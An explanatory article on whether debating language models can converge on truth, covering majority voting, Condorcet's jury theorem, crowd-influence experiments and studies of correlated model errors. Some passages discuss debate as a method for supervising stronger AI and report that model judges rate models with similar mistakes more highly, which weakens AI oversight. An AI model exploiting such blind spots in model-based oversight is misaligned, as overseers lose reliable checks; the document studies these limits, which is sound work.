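# Can debating AI models converge on truth? Argument, consensus and retraining as a route to general intelligence

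## The proposal: models that argue, people who guide, and results that return to training

In multi-agent debate, several AI language models work on the same question, read one another's answers, and then revise their own or attack the others'. Researchers use debate to get more accurate answers from existing models and to help people supervise models on questions those people could not settle alone. A more ambitious proposal combines these two uses and trains new models on the outcome of each debate. The new models then debate in turn, and supporters expect the cycle to approach the truth even though every model started from biased data. Some supporters also expect it to lead to artificial general intelligence, a system able to do roughly any intellectual work that people can do.

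Written out, the loop runs as follows:

1. Models learn from a large body of human text, including its errors, gaps and prejudices.
2. Several models answer the same question and argue over their answers.
3. People reward the outcome, correct it, or choose between the competing answers.
4. The answers that come out on top become training data.
5. The newly trained models return to step 2.

The parts of this loop come from separate lines of work. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) built something close to a working version in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*. Three copies of a small language model debate a problem, usually a mathematical one. The answer most copies hold at the end counts as right, and training pushes the model toward the reasoning that led to it and away from reasoning that led to other answers. The majority answer is a pseudo-label,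 meaning that the models produced it themselves but training treats it as known to be correct. Samanta and colleagues describe a "positive feedback loop" in which better models hold better debates and better debates yield better training data. Their procedure needs no ground truth, meaning correct answers established independently of the models. It also lacks step 3, because people supply the questions but don't reward or correct anything after that.

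### The machinery behind the steps

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, explains that during training an algorithm adjusts these weights whenever the model makes mistakes. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. This task treats a false sentence the same as a true one that people write just as often. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem that nobody can vouch for the quality of the text and that the models confidently state falsehoods.

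A pretrained model is also awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes one that was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, went on to the governor of Florida, and then produced a string of fragments that look like scraps of web pages. A model with further training answered the same prompt in two sentences, with Bush's dates in office, and stopped. The further training mostly changed how the model used a fact it already had.

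Part of that further training is fine-tuning, which continues adjusting the weights on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model has no examples to imitate. It produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on where the scores come from.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's preferences. In the usual arrangement, described in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions guide the first model's training. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the method assumes that raters recognise good answers and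 that the reward model reproduces their preferences faithfully. Raters may also disagree with each other, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* notes that most of the major papers on the method do not report how much their raters agreed.

Lambert's account of training bears directly on step 3. He says preference training mostly changes a model's style and improves its capability less. A newer technique, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, improves performance in fields where answers can be checked with a verifier. A verifier is something outside the models that can reject a wrong answer, such as a proof checker, a program test or a measurement. "People guide the models" can therefore mean either that people pass on the result of a check or that they report which answer they liked.

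Sampling is how a model turns its probabilities into text. It draws each next word at random, with more likely words drawn more often. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely words. At zero the model gives practically the same answer every time, while at higher settings it can answer the same question differently on each run. This variation gives copies of one model something to debate. Debate therefore depends on disagreement between samples, yet Samanta and colleagues train models to reduce that disagreement.

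A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Most of the evidence about debate comes from benchmarks, so most of it concerns questions whose answers were already known. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute says in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* (2024) that findings from questions with clearly right and wrong answers may hold for mathematics but fail where the answer is less clear-cut or needs nuance.

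### Why the loop might work

The case for the loop begins with the idea that the models can all be biased, as long as their biases differ. If five developers train five models on different text with different methods, and each model has its own weak spots, then a false answer that one model favors is one the others are unlikely to give. The true answer is the one that all five have a common reason to give.

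In a debate, a single model with a good objection might lead four others to change their answers, whereas a vote would overrule it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) base their proposal in *AI safety via debate* on a similar claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they add that only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting. Du and colleagues report cases in which every copy of a model began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the opening answers could not have done.

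The gains could also accumulate. If each round of debate yields slightly better answers than any one model would have given, and training fixes the improvement in the weights, the next round starts from a higher level. Game-playing programs are an encouraging precedent. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, and Irving and colleagues describe its games as debates, with moves and countermoves as the arguments and rebuttals. In MIT News' *Multi-AI collaboration helps reasoning and factual accuracy in large language models*, Du, the first author of the 2023 work, expressed the hope that language models trained on debates could improve their factuality and reasoning "autonomously, reducing reliance on human feedback".

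Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues go further in *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*. They trained a model on debates with itself, mostly on synthetic data, and said the approach had "a chance of bootstrapping language model reasoning into superhuman territory", provided several further advances arrive. Chang's *Unlocking the Wisdom of Multi-LLM Collaborative Intelligence* (2024) also goes further, presenting the coordination of many models as a path to general intelligence.

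These arguments are reasonable, but each depends on a condition that the loop does not supply. The Go precedent is the clearest case. The rules of Go decide who has won, and Irving and colleagues say that the rules take the place of the human judge. AlphaZero did not need its copies to agree on whether a position was lost. Questions about history or medicine have no such scoring rule, and without one the loop has to get its signal from the models' agreement or from people's approval.

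The argument from differences also depends on the models making different mistakes. MBZUAI's *How AI collaboration during training can improve reasoning* (2026) reports a theorem that a stronger and a weaker model together can improve on the stronger one by at most the probability that the weaker one is right where the stronger one is wrong. If the two err on the same questions, the gain is zero. Reaching the maximum also requires a way to pick the right answer out of the two.

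### Two families of debate

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described a mind as a great many simple agents that are not intelligent alone but produce intelligence by interacting. Du and colleagues name the book as their inspiration. The resemblance is looser than the shared name suggests, because each of their agents is a complete language model, and most of their experiments use copies of the same one.

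In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In their game, two models each answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One side's win is the other's loss, and the models learn by playing against each other. Language models were then too weak for a real trial, so the work was theoretical apart from a small experiment with images. Five years later Du and colleagues, mostly at MIT, used a similar-looking method for a different purpose, to make models' answers more accurate. Several copies of ChatGPT answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own over a few rounds. The copies' common answer was right more often than the answer of a single copy.

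The 2018 design is judged debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a separate judge, human or model, decides between them. The 2023 design is consensus-seeking debate, in which several models answer, read each other's answers and revise. A vote or plain agreement then determines the group's final answer. A few designs mix features of both. In *SocraSynth* (Chang, 2024), for example, a human moderator guides two models that hold opposite views.

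The two kinds of debate reward opposite behavior. A model that drops its answer when it meets a better one is doing what the designers of consensus-seeking debate want, but in judged debate it loses. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. A debater who proposes Alaska and then switches to Hawaii under criticism should lose, because the opponent's objection to Alaska was good enough. The two kinds of debate also return different results to training. Judged debate returns the judge's verdict as a reward for winning, so the debaters learn to argue in whatever way convinces the judge, while consensus-seeking debate returns the agreed answer itself as a pseudo-label.

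Evidence about one family therefore doesn't carry over to the other without further argument. If a judge picks the right answer more often after hearing two opposing cases, that doesn't show where the debaters would have ended up by talking among themselves. If copies of a model do better at arithmetic after reading each other's work, that doesn't show whether a layperson could referee a dispute between experts. Yet the literature often conflates the two. Samanta and colleagues cite the 2018 proposal as a method that uses consensus across models, which it is not. Quanta Magazine separates the families in the text of its article, but its headline describes models as converging on truth. In the main experiments it covers, debaters defended rival answers before a judge, and it was judges who changed their answers. Both lines of research remain active. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*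 (2026), written in collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute, continues the work on judged debate.

### Three meanings of "converge", and a myth about the tongue

Debating models can be said to converge when they agree with one another, when their answers stop changing, or when their answer is correct. Two models that keep rival answers round after round are stable but don't agree, and a group may agree in one round and disagree in the next. Du and colleagues distinguish agreement from correctness in their results. They note that nothing guarantees a common answer, but find that the models usually reach one. They also report that this answer was sometimes wrong, even though the models kept affirming it confidently.

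Anyone watching a debate can see whether the models agree and whether their answers are stable, even without knowing the subject. Checking whether those answers are correct requires ground truth or a verifier. A training loop with neither can measure only agreement and stability, so it will train on those.

Suppose five models are asked which part of the tongue tastes sweetness. Taste buds all over the tongue respond to sweetness, but generations of schoolbooks printed a map that put sweetness at the tip and bitterness at the back. If most of the text the models learned from repeats this map, it is a shared misconception, meaning a wrong belief that most models in a group hold, typically because they learned it from the same kind of data.

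Suppose four models answer "the tip" and one answers "all of it". A majority vote, which takes the most frequent answer among models that have not seen each other's answers, selects the myth. In a debate, the fifth model can point out that sugar on the back of the tongue still tastes sweet, which may persuade the other four if they respond to reasons. But if the models follow the majority instead, the fifth switches its answer and all five agree on the myth. The human raters in step 3 may have learned from the same schoolbooks and prefer the familiar answer. Step 4 then turns "the tip" into a pseudo-label, and training on it makes the next five models more likely to give that answer from the start.

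If all five say "the tip" at the start, they have nothing to argue about. Du and colleagues found that when many copies of a model all gave the same answer, it was very difficult to persuade any of them to change it. They suggest that this resistance might be a measure of the model's confidence. By that measure, confidence in "the tip" would be high. A drop of sugar water would settle the question in seconds, but someone has to think of trying it, and none of the five steps requires that.

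The tongue map is such a famous myth that corrections are in print too, and a current model may well have learned those instead. It stands in here for beliefs that fewer people have corrected.

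## Pooling answers: when a majority is more reliable than one model

Combining several models' answers by majority vote takes less computation than having the models debate, because each model answers only once. Debate is worth the extra computation only if it does better than the vote.

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how a group's size affects its chance of deciding correctly by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives his theorem in modern form, for a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. It also assumes that voters are right or wrong independently, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is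 correct rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

A majority vote strengthens whatever tendency the voters already have. If five voters are each independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time (exactly three are right 34.6% of the time, exactly four 25.9%, and all five 7.8%). With 25 voters the figure is 85%, and with 101 it is 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time with five voters and about 2% with 101.

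Models often choose among more than two answers, so a voter can be right less than half the time and still help the group reach the right answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of its samples and each of six wrong answers in 10%. With enough samples, the right answer wins easily. If one wrong answer instead appears in 45% of the samples, that answer wins. Separate samples from one model on a fixed question are independent, because the model makes a new draw from the same probabilities each time. But even a thousand samples only show which answer the model gives most often. If that answer is "the tip" in the tongue example, the vote is more likely to be wrong than a single sample.

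Condorcet also assumed that the voters are equally good. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) compared seven older models on 555 multiple-choice questions. The best was right 95.3% of the time and the worst 63.2%, so all seven were right well over half the time. Their most frequent answer was right only 88.6% of the time, because weaker voters can outvote a stronger one. If one voter is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 65% of the time, their majority is right about 85% of the time.

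At least one of the seven models had the right answer on 99.8% of the questions. Nee and colleagues also tried weighting each model's vote by how well it did on other questions with known answers. The weighted vote reached 96.2% accuracy, slightly better than the best model alone. But the weights depend on known answers, which the proposed loop doesn't have.

### What averaging does to bias

The case for the loop allows every model to be biased as long as the biases differ. For numerical answers, a short formula shows how far that is true. Suppose *n* models estimate the height of a tower. All of them share a bias *b*, and each also has an error of its own with variance *s*². The correlation between any two models' own errors is *r*, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always move together. The expected squared error of the average is then

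*b*² + *r*·*s*² + (1 − *r*)·*s*²/*n*

The variance of an average of *n* errors is a sum divided by *n*². The sum has *n* terms of size *s*², one for each model, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of size *r*·*s*², one for each ordered pair of models. Simplifying gives the second and third parts of the formula. The first part is the shared bias, which averaging does not change.

Only the last part shrinks as *n* grows. If the shared bias is 10 meters, *s* is 20 meters and *r* is 0.25, one model has a typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) of about 22 meters. The typical error falls to about 16 meters for the average of five models and about 14 for the average of a hundred. Adding more models will not bring it below 14. With no shared bias and no correlation, the average of a hundred models would have a typical error of about 2 meters.

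If one model tends to guess high and another low for unrelated reasons, those biases belong to the last part and average out. A bias that some of the models share, perhaps because they learned from the same data, raises *r*, and a bias that all of them share is part of *b*. The argument from differing biases therefore applies only to biases that are unrelated across models. The answers alone don't show how large *b* is, because a group with a large shared bias can have exactly the same spread as a group with none.

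The same formula gives the effective number of independent voters, meaning the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the correlated ones in the group. Leaving shared bias aside, the average of *n* correlated estimates has the same variance as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·*r*)

independent ones. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/*r* and stops there.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to ten language models acting as judges, each picking the better of two responses. The average error correlation between two judges was 0.21, so the ten counted as about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, a hundred judges would count as 4.6, and adding more could never raise the count above 4.8. Correlations between other models are higher in some cases and lower in others. Hossain and colleagues warn that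 this effective number of judges measures lost information and does not predict how often a majority will be right. That also depends on which questions the judges get wrong.

### Ordinary questions and misleading ones

Voters can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists causes that push separate votes the same way, including shared evidence, concepts and methods. For language models, the obvious counterparts are overlapping training text and similar training methods.

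The independence assumption is easier to defend for one question at a time. Once the question is fixed, along with everything misleading about it, two models' answers may well be independent. But then each voter must be more likely to be right than wrong on every question, and on some questions most voters are wrong. Voters may be competent enough on average across all questions, but their errors are then concentrated on the same questions and are no longer independent. The encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension, because each assumption is plausible under some description of the problem but the two are almost never plausible under the same one.

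Suppose one fifth of all questions are misleading, like the one about the tongue. Each model has a 20% chance of answering a misleading question correctly and an 80% chance on any other question. On any given question, the models answer independently of one another.

| Voters | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 77% |
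| 25 | 99.96% | 0.04% | just under 80% |

Voting improves accuracy overall, and most of the possible gain comes from the first few voters. Adding voters makes the majority almost certain to be right on ordinary questions but almost certain to be wrong on misleading ones, of which a single model gets one in five right. Accuracy can't pass 80%, however many models vote. This is consistent with what the encyclopedia calls the competence-sensitive jury theorem, which applies when voters are at least as likely to lean toward the truth by any given amount as to lean away from it by the same amount. The accuracy of a very large majority is then the share of questions on which voters lean toward the truth, plus half the share on which they lean neither way.

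Agreement is also much weaker evidence here than it appears. Suppose each question has two possible answers. Five models all give the same wrong answer on 6.6% of questions. If their errors were independent, with the same average accuracy of 68%, this would happen on only 0.3%. Someone who knew that average and assumed independence would expect a unanimous answer to be right 98% of the time, but it is right 80% of the time. A developer who trained only on unanimous answers would therefore still be training on a wrong pseudo-label one time in five.

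A variation on the table's example supports the warning from Hossain and colleagues. The error correlation in that example is about 0.26. Suppose the models are instead right 92% of the time on half the questions and 44% of the time on the other half. Average accuracy is still 68% and the correlation is still about 0.26, so a group of any given size has the same effective number of voters as before. But the majority vote of a large group is now wrong on nearly all of the harder half, and adding voters eventually lowers overall accuracy toward 50%.

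According to the encyclopedia, these ceilings may not apply to a group in which every new member brings new evidence, such as several doctors who each run their own test on the same patient. Even then, the tests must not share a flaw. Five more models that had learned from the same schoolbooks would add no new evidence about the tongue.

### When people see each other's estimates

Unlike a vote, a debate lets participants influence one another. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how such influence affects the accuracy of groups of people. They had 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, estimate facts such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border. Each student answered each question five times. Between rounds, the students saw either the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or, in the control condition,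 nothing about the others' answers. They earned money for accurate estimates but not for agreeing.

Seeing the others' estimates sharply narrowed the spread, but the error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly. The students nevertheless became more confident. The true answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the estimates than the middle, which made their range a worse guide to the answer than it had been before the exchange. In the control condition, the spread and the group's error hardly changed.

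The group's error declined slightly, mostly among students who saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues trace this to the kind of question they asked, where a few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary average far too high. Switzerland had 198 murders in 2006, for example, but the average first guess was 838. The geometric mean of the guesses, which gives extreme values much less weight, was 174. They used the geometric mean to measure the group's error but showed students the ordinary average, which drew their low estimates up toward the truth. They acknowledge that other questions might produce a different effect.

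Farrell (2011) raised a sharper objection in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, pointing out that the students' individual estimates had improved in the same data. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed and explained that both findings follow from one identity: the average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of the estimates. If the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, individuals must improve on average. Rauhut's concern was that an outsider who consults the group may treat its members as independent experts when they no longer are.

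Suppose the true value is 100 and five people guess 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Their average is 110, so the group's squared error is 100. The average individual squared error is 900, which is the group's error plus the variance of the guesses, 800. If they talk and all settle on 120, the average individual error falls from 900 to 400, but the group's error rises from 100 to 400.

Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, found this pattern beyond the Zurich experiment. They reanalyzed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers, including the one by Lorenz and colleagues. Estimates drew closer together in 90% of the trials. In groups whose structure didn't give a few people most of the influence, people who revised their estimates were more likely to improve them than to make them worse, even when the group's average got worse. When a few people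 did have most of the influence and the group's average got worse, revising was no more likely to improve an estimate than to worsen it.

Which of the two errors matters depends on how the answers are used. When people talk and then decide separately, the individual error matters, and talking usually reduces it. The loop keeps one answer per question as its pseudo-label, so there the group's error matters. If each model in a debate simply moved to the average of the opening answers, every debate would make the typical model more accurate, but the result would be no better than pooling those answers without a debate. A fair test therefore compares the debate's final answer with a vote on the opening answers, not with one model working alone.

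Exchange can also improve the group's answer if the more accurate people revise less. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) compared networks of 40 people with a control group whose members revised alone. Their *Reply to Bruggeman* (2017) uses simulations to show that the average can improve in a network without dominant members when the more accurate people give more weight to their own estimates. Pilgrim and Becker similarly derive that the group's average improves, up to a point, when more accurate people have more influence, and gets worse when people are drawn more strongly toward those already close to the average. They could not check this in the six datasets, which don't record how much influence each person had. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2012 modeling study, concludes that whether influence helps depends on how diverse and how accurate the group was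 at the start.

Those conditions are hard to meet on misleading questions, where the majority may be confidently wrong. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes an experiment in which participants could say they were unsure. Those who began unsure learned more from the exchange than those who began with a confident wrong answer. Confident wrong answers were common from the start, and social influence made them more common.

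## How far models share the same errors

The main objection to the loop is that models with the same blind spots cannot correct each other. How serious this is depends on how often models make the same errors. Several research groups have measured this overlap, and their results differ a good deal by type of question.

### Two ways to share an error

Raw agreement between two models is a poor guide to how far they share errors, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. For two independent models that are each right half the time, the figure is 50%. The accurate pair matches more often, even though both pairs share errors only by chance.

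A fairer measure removes the matches that chance would produce. Let *c* be the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *e* the share expected of unrelated models with the same accuracies. Then

(*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for models that always succeed and fail together. If the two 90% models matched on 91% of questions instead of 82%, the result would be 0.5.

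*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that this measure treats two models as alike whenever both are wrong, even if they gave different wrong answers. The difference matters in a vote, because three wrong models can outvote two right ones only if all three give the same wrong answer. The paper therefore compares the models' answers, including the probability each model gives to each option, and again subtracts the agreement expected by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

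Models can fail on the same questions, and they can also choose the same wrong answers when they fail. Wrong unanimity, where all the models give the same wrong answer, requires both. Error correlation, as researchers usually calculate it, measures only whether models fail on the same questions.

### Comparisons across many models

Kim and colleagues used published answers from two leaderboards, Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions). When two models on Helm were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Nearly all pairs of models exceeded the chance rate on both leaderboards.

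Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, since some wrong options seem plausible to anyone. But shared errors make a vote less reliable whatever their cause.

Choosing models from different companies only modestly reduces the errors they share. When two models both answered a question wrongly on the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer raised the chance that they gave the same wrong answer by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer raised it by 2.2 points. Even without those links, two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions they both missed on Hugging Face, and two from different companies did so for about 60% on Helm. Accuracy made a larger difference than a shared developer on Helm, where the regression predicts about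 74% agreement for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If that continues, each new generation will make fewer errors, but debating models will find the remaining errors harder to catch.

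Using another model as a judge doesn't avoid shared errors. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers corrected for those models' actual accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues, this happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given that answer itself, and marks down models that answer correctly.

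Hossain and colleagues found that accurate judges with correlated errors can outperform weaker judges whose errors are more independent. Their ten judges, whose average error correlation was 0.21, were five small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with two prompts each. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. On 400 pairs of responses, each of these three picked the better response 91–93% of the time. Their average error correlation was 0.56, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the five small models with one prompt each. Voting added very little to the three leading models' accuracy, since each was already so accurate on its own.

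### Five models and five ways to count votes

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether any way of pooling answers makes models more truthful when nothing outside them can check the result. They used five open-weight models from three families, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. Of the 335 two-choice questions, 100 were factual, 100 were about common sense, 100 required forecasting events that happened after the models' training data ended, and 35 came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two temperatures. They pooled the answers within each model and also across all five, which gave 125 votes per question.

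The study tested five voting rules. The first is a plain majority vote, and the second takes the most confident answer. The third weights each vote by the model's stated confidence, and the fourth weights it by how popular the model expected its answer to be. The fifth, known as "surprisingly popular", is meant to find the correct answer even when most voters are wrong. Each voter gives an answer and predicts how the others will vote, and the rule picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted.

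Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% of the group to agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg and correctly predict that 80% will say yes. On average, people predict that 8% will say no, but 20% do, so the rule picks "no". The rule depends on a minority that knows the answer and also knows that the majority doesn't.

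No rule for combining answers consistently beat a single sample. On the factual questions, a majority vote over one model's own samples raised accuracy from 74% to 80% for one model and from 75% to 77% for another, but did not change it for the other three. On the forecasts, every method did about as well as a coin toss. The models predicted each other's votes well, but their confidence was a poor guide to correctness. The "surprisingly popular" rule depends on a better-informed minority of models, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no reliable sign of one.

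The forecasting result is weaker evidence for shared misconceptions than it may seem. If none of the models has useful information about a future event, a majority vote would be right only about half the time, even if their errors were independent. The question samples are also small. With 100 questions, the margin of error on a majority vote's accuracy is nearly plus or minus ten percentage points, so a consistent gain of two or three points could easily go undetected.

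The exam subset is even harder to interpret. Accuracy there was 5.7%, or two questions out of 35, when guessing would get half right. Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that leading models of the time answered correctly. Since the questions in this subset have only two possible answers, they are mostly ones on which models choose the wrong answer. The researchers report that reversing the "surprisingly popular" rule's choices on this subset would have given 80% accuracy, but reversing almost any method's choices would score well on such questions. They also say in an appendix that the rule brought large gains on these questions, which contradicts both the main text and the results for single models, where the rule scored between 8% and 29%.

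On the common-sense questions, the majority vote was more than 20 points less accurate than a single sample for three of the four models tested. A scoring problem seems more likely than a real effect of that size. A real effect could occur if the samples were split fairly evenly on most of the questions the vote got wrong, but then the winning answer should often change when the samples are drawn again. It differed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases.

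Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also ran a control with no right answers. They showed the models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. If models agreed only because they had learned the same facts, their choices should have been unrelated, but some pairs had a correlation (Cohen's kappa) as high as 0.35. Kappa allows for a general preference for one letter, so these models must have been reacting to the strings in similar ways. Perhaps a capital B in the string nudged both toward B. The control shows that models can agree without any shared knowledge, but not how much of their agreement on real questions arises this way.

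### Mathematics and the model jury

Majority voting is known to work well in mathematics, and it can do so without a verifier to filter out wrong answers. In data from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues on a standard mathematics benchmark, the most frequent of a model's 200 unfiltered answers was right on between 74% and 96% of problems, depending on the model. The existence of verifiers, which is how they explain voting's success in mathematics, therefore can't be the whole explanation. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* (2026), apparently a later version of the same study, says in its summary that voting can work well for problems whose answers "can be checked". This claim is easier to defend because it describes the problems and doesn't require anyone to do the checking.

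The best direct evidence for voting without a verifier comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), a single-author preprint. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and Liu compared three ways of choosing among them. The first took the most frequent answer. The second had a single model score each solution and took the one with the highest score. The third used a "jury" of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each juror solved the problem alone, without seeing the 12 solutions, and the solution whose answer matched the most jurors' answers won. The last column of the table gives the share of problems for which at least one of the 12 solutions was right, which no selection method can exceed.

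| Benchmark (number of questions) | Most frequent answer | One model scores solutions | Jury | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics (30) | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics (30) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| MATH-500, mathematics (500) | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad problems (674) | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
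| GSM8K, school mathematics (1,319) | 96.7% | 95.9% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| GPQA, graduate science (198) | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge (1,000) | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The jury beat the single-model scorer on all seven benchmarks, and the result held when DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the solutions. The jury also matched or beat all four models trained specifically to judge solutions on the benchmarks where Liu compared them. Its 20-point lead over choosing the most frequent answer on AIME 2024 amounts to only six problems, but it also shows a clear gain of about seven points on OlympiadBench, which has 674 problems.

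Some of this gain could come from bringing in better models. To separate that from the effect of mixing different models, Liu compared mixed groups with groups of repeated samples from one model, keeping average accuracy the same. The mixed groups scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from slightly negative to 3.6 points. Liu also acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the best juror when the jurors are very unequal. A jury can still be useful in that case because it doesn't require knowing which juror is best.

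The errors of Liu's models were correlated, on average by 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between models of one family, and 0.47 between models of different families. By the formula for effective voters, four models with a correlation of 0.47 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent voters. Voting can still help because the correlation only measures whether models fail on the same questions, and models that fail together may still give different wrong answers.

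Liu calls wrong unanimity the "shared-error floor", since no method based on agreement can detect it. In its simplest form, the floor for *M* models is

*sᴹ* × (the probability that all *M* are wrong)

where *s* is the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the particular wrong answer that attracts the others. Suppose four models all fail on 20% of questions. If *s* is 0.9, they agree on the same wrong answer on about 13% of all questions. If *s* is 0.5, they do so on just over 1%. A version of the formula that allows for several popular wrong answers predicted the measured floors to within about one percentage point on average. Using it requires ground truth for a sample of questions, because someone has to establish how often the models are wrong.

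Liu measured a floor of zero on both AIME sets, 0.4% on MATH-500, 1.4% on GSM8K, 3.0% on GPQA, 4.0% on OlympiadBench and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. The OlympiadBench result doesn't fit Liu's description of the floor as near zero in mathematics and higher in science.

Two-answer questions are in one respect the least favorable setting for voting, because any two models that get one wrong have given the same wrong answer. This casts doubt on Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' choice of these questions as the most favorable setting. Their results are good evidence about yes/no questions but may understate what voting can do when a question has hundreds of possible wrong answers.

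### Where shared errors come from

Overlapping training text is the most obvious source of shared errors. None of these studies tests this directly by training models on separate text, but the joint errors that Liu examined are consistent with it. All four jurors gave the same wrong answer to six GPQA questions. In one case, they reported a quantity of energy per mole, as textbooks usually do, when the answer key gave it per gram. In another, they linked an absorption line to its best-known astronomical source, but the key gave a different one. These look like habits learned from the same material, although the energy answer was arguably wrong only in its unit.

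Similar training methods may also lead models to share errors. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions, and that models with a quite different internal design were not clearly more diverse. Hossain and colleagues tested one possible cause by giving three small models additional training on people's preferences. Their error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The training was brief and used only about 200 examples, so the result is weak evidence about the much longer training that commercial models receive.

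A model trained on an older model's text may also learn its mistakes along with its skills. Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer partly for this reason, but developers can train on the output of other companies' models too. Kim and colleagues mention a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though they know of no public link between the two. These studies can't show how much of the similarity comes from such copying. The proposed loop would add to the copying, since its models learn from answers that other models produced.

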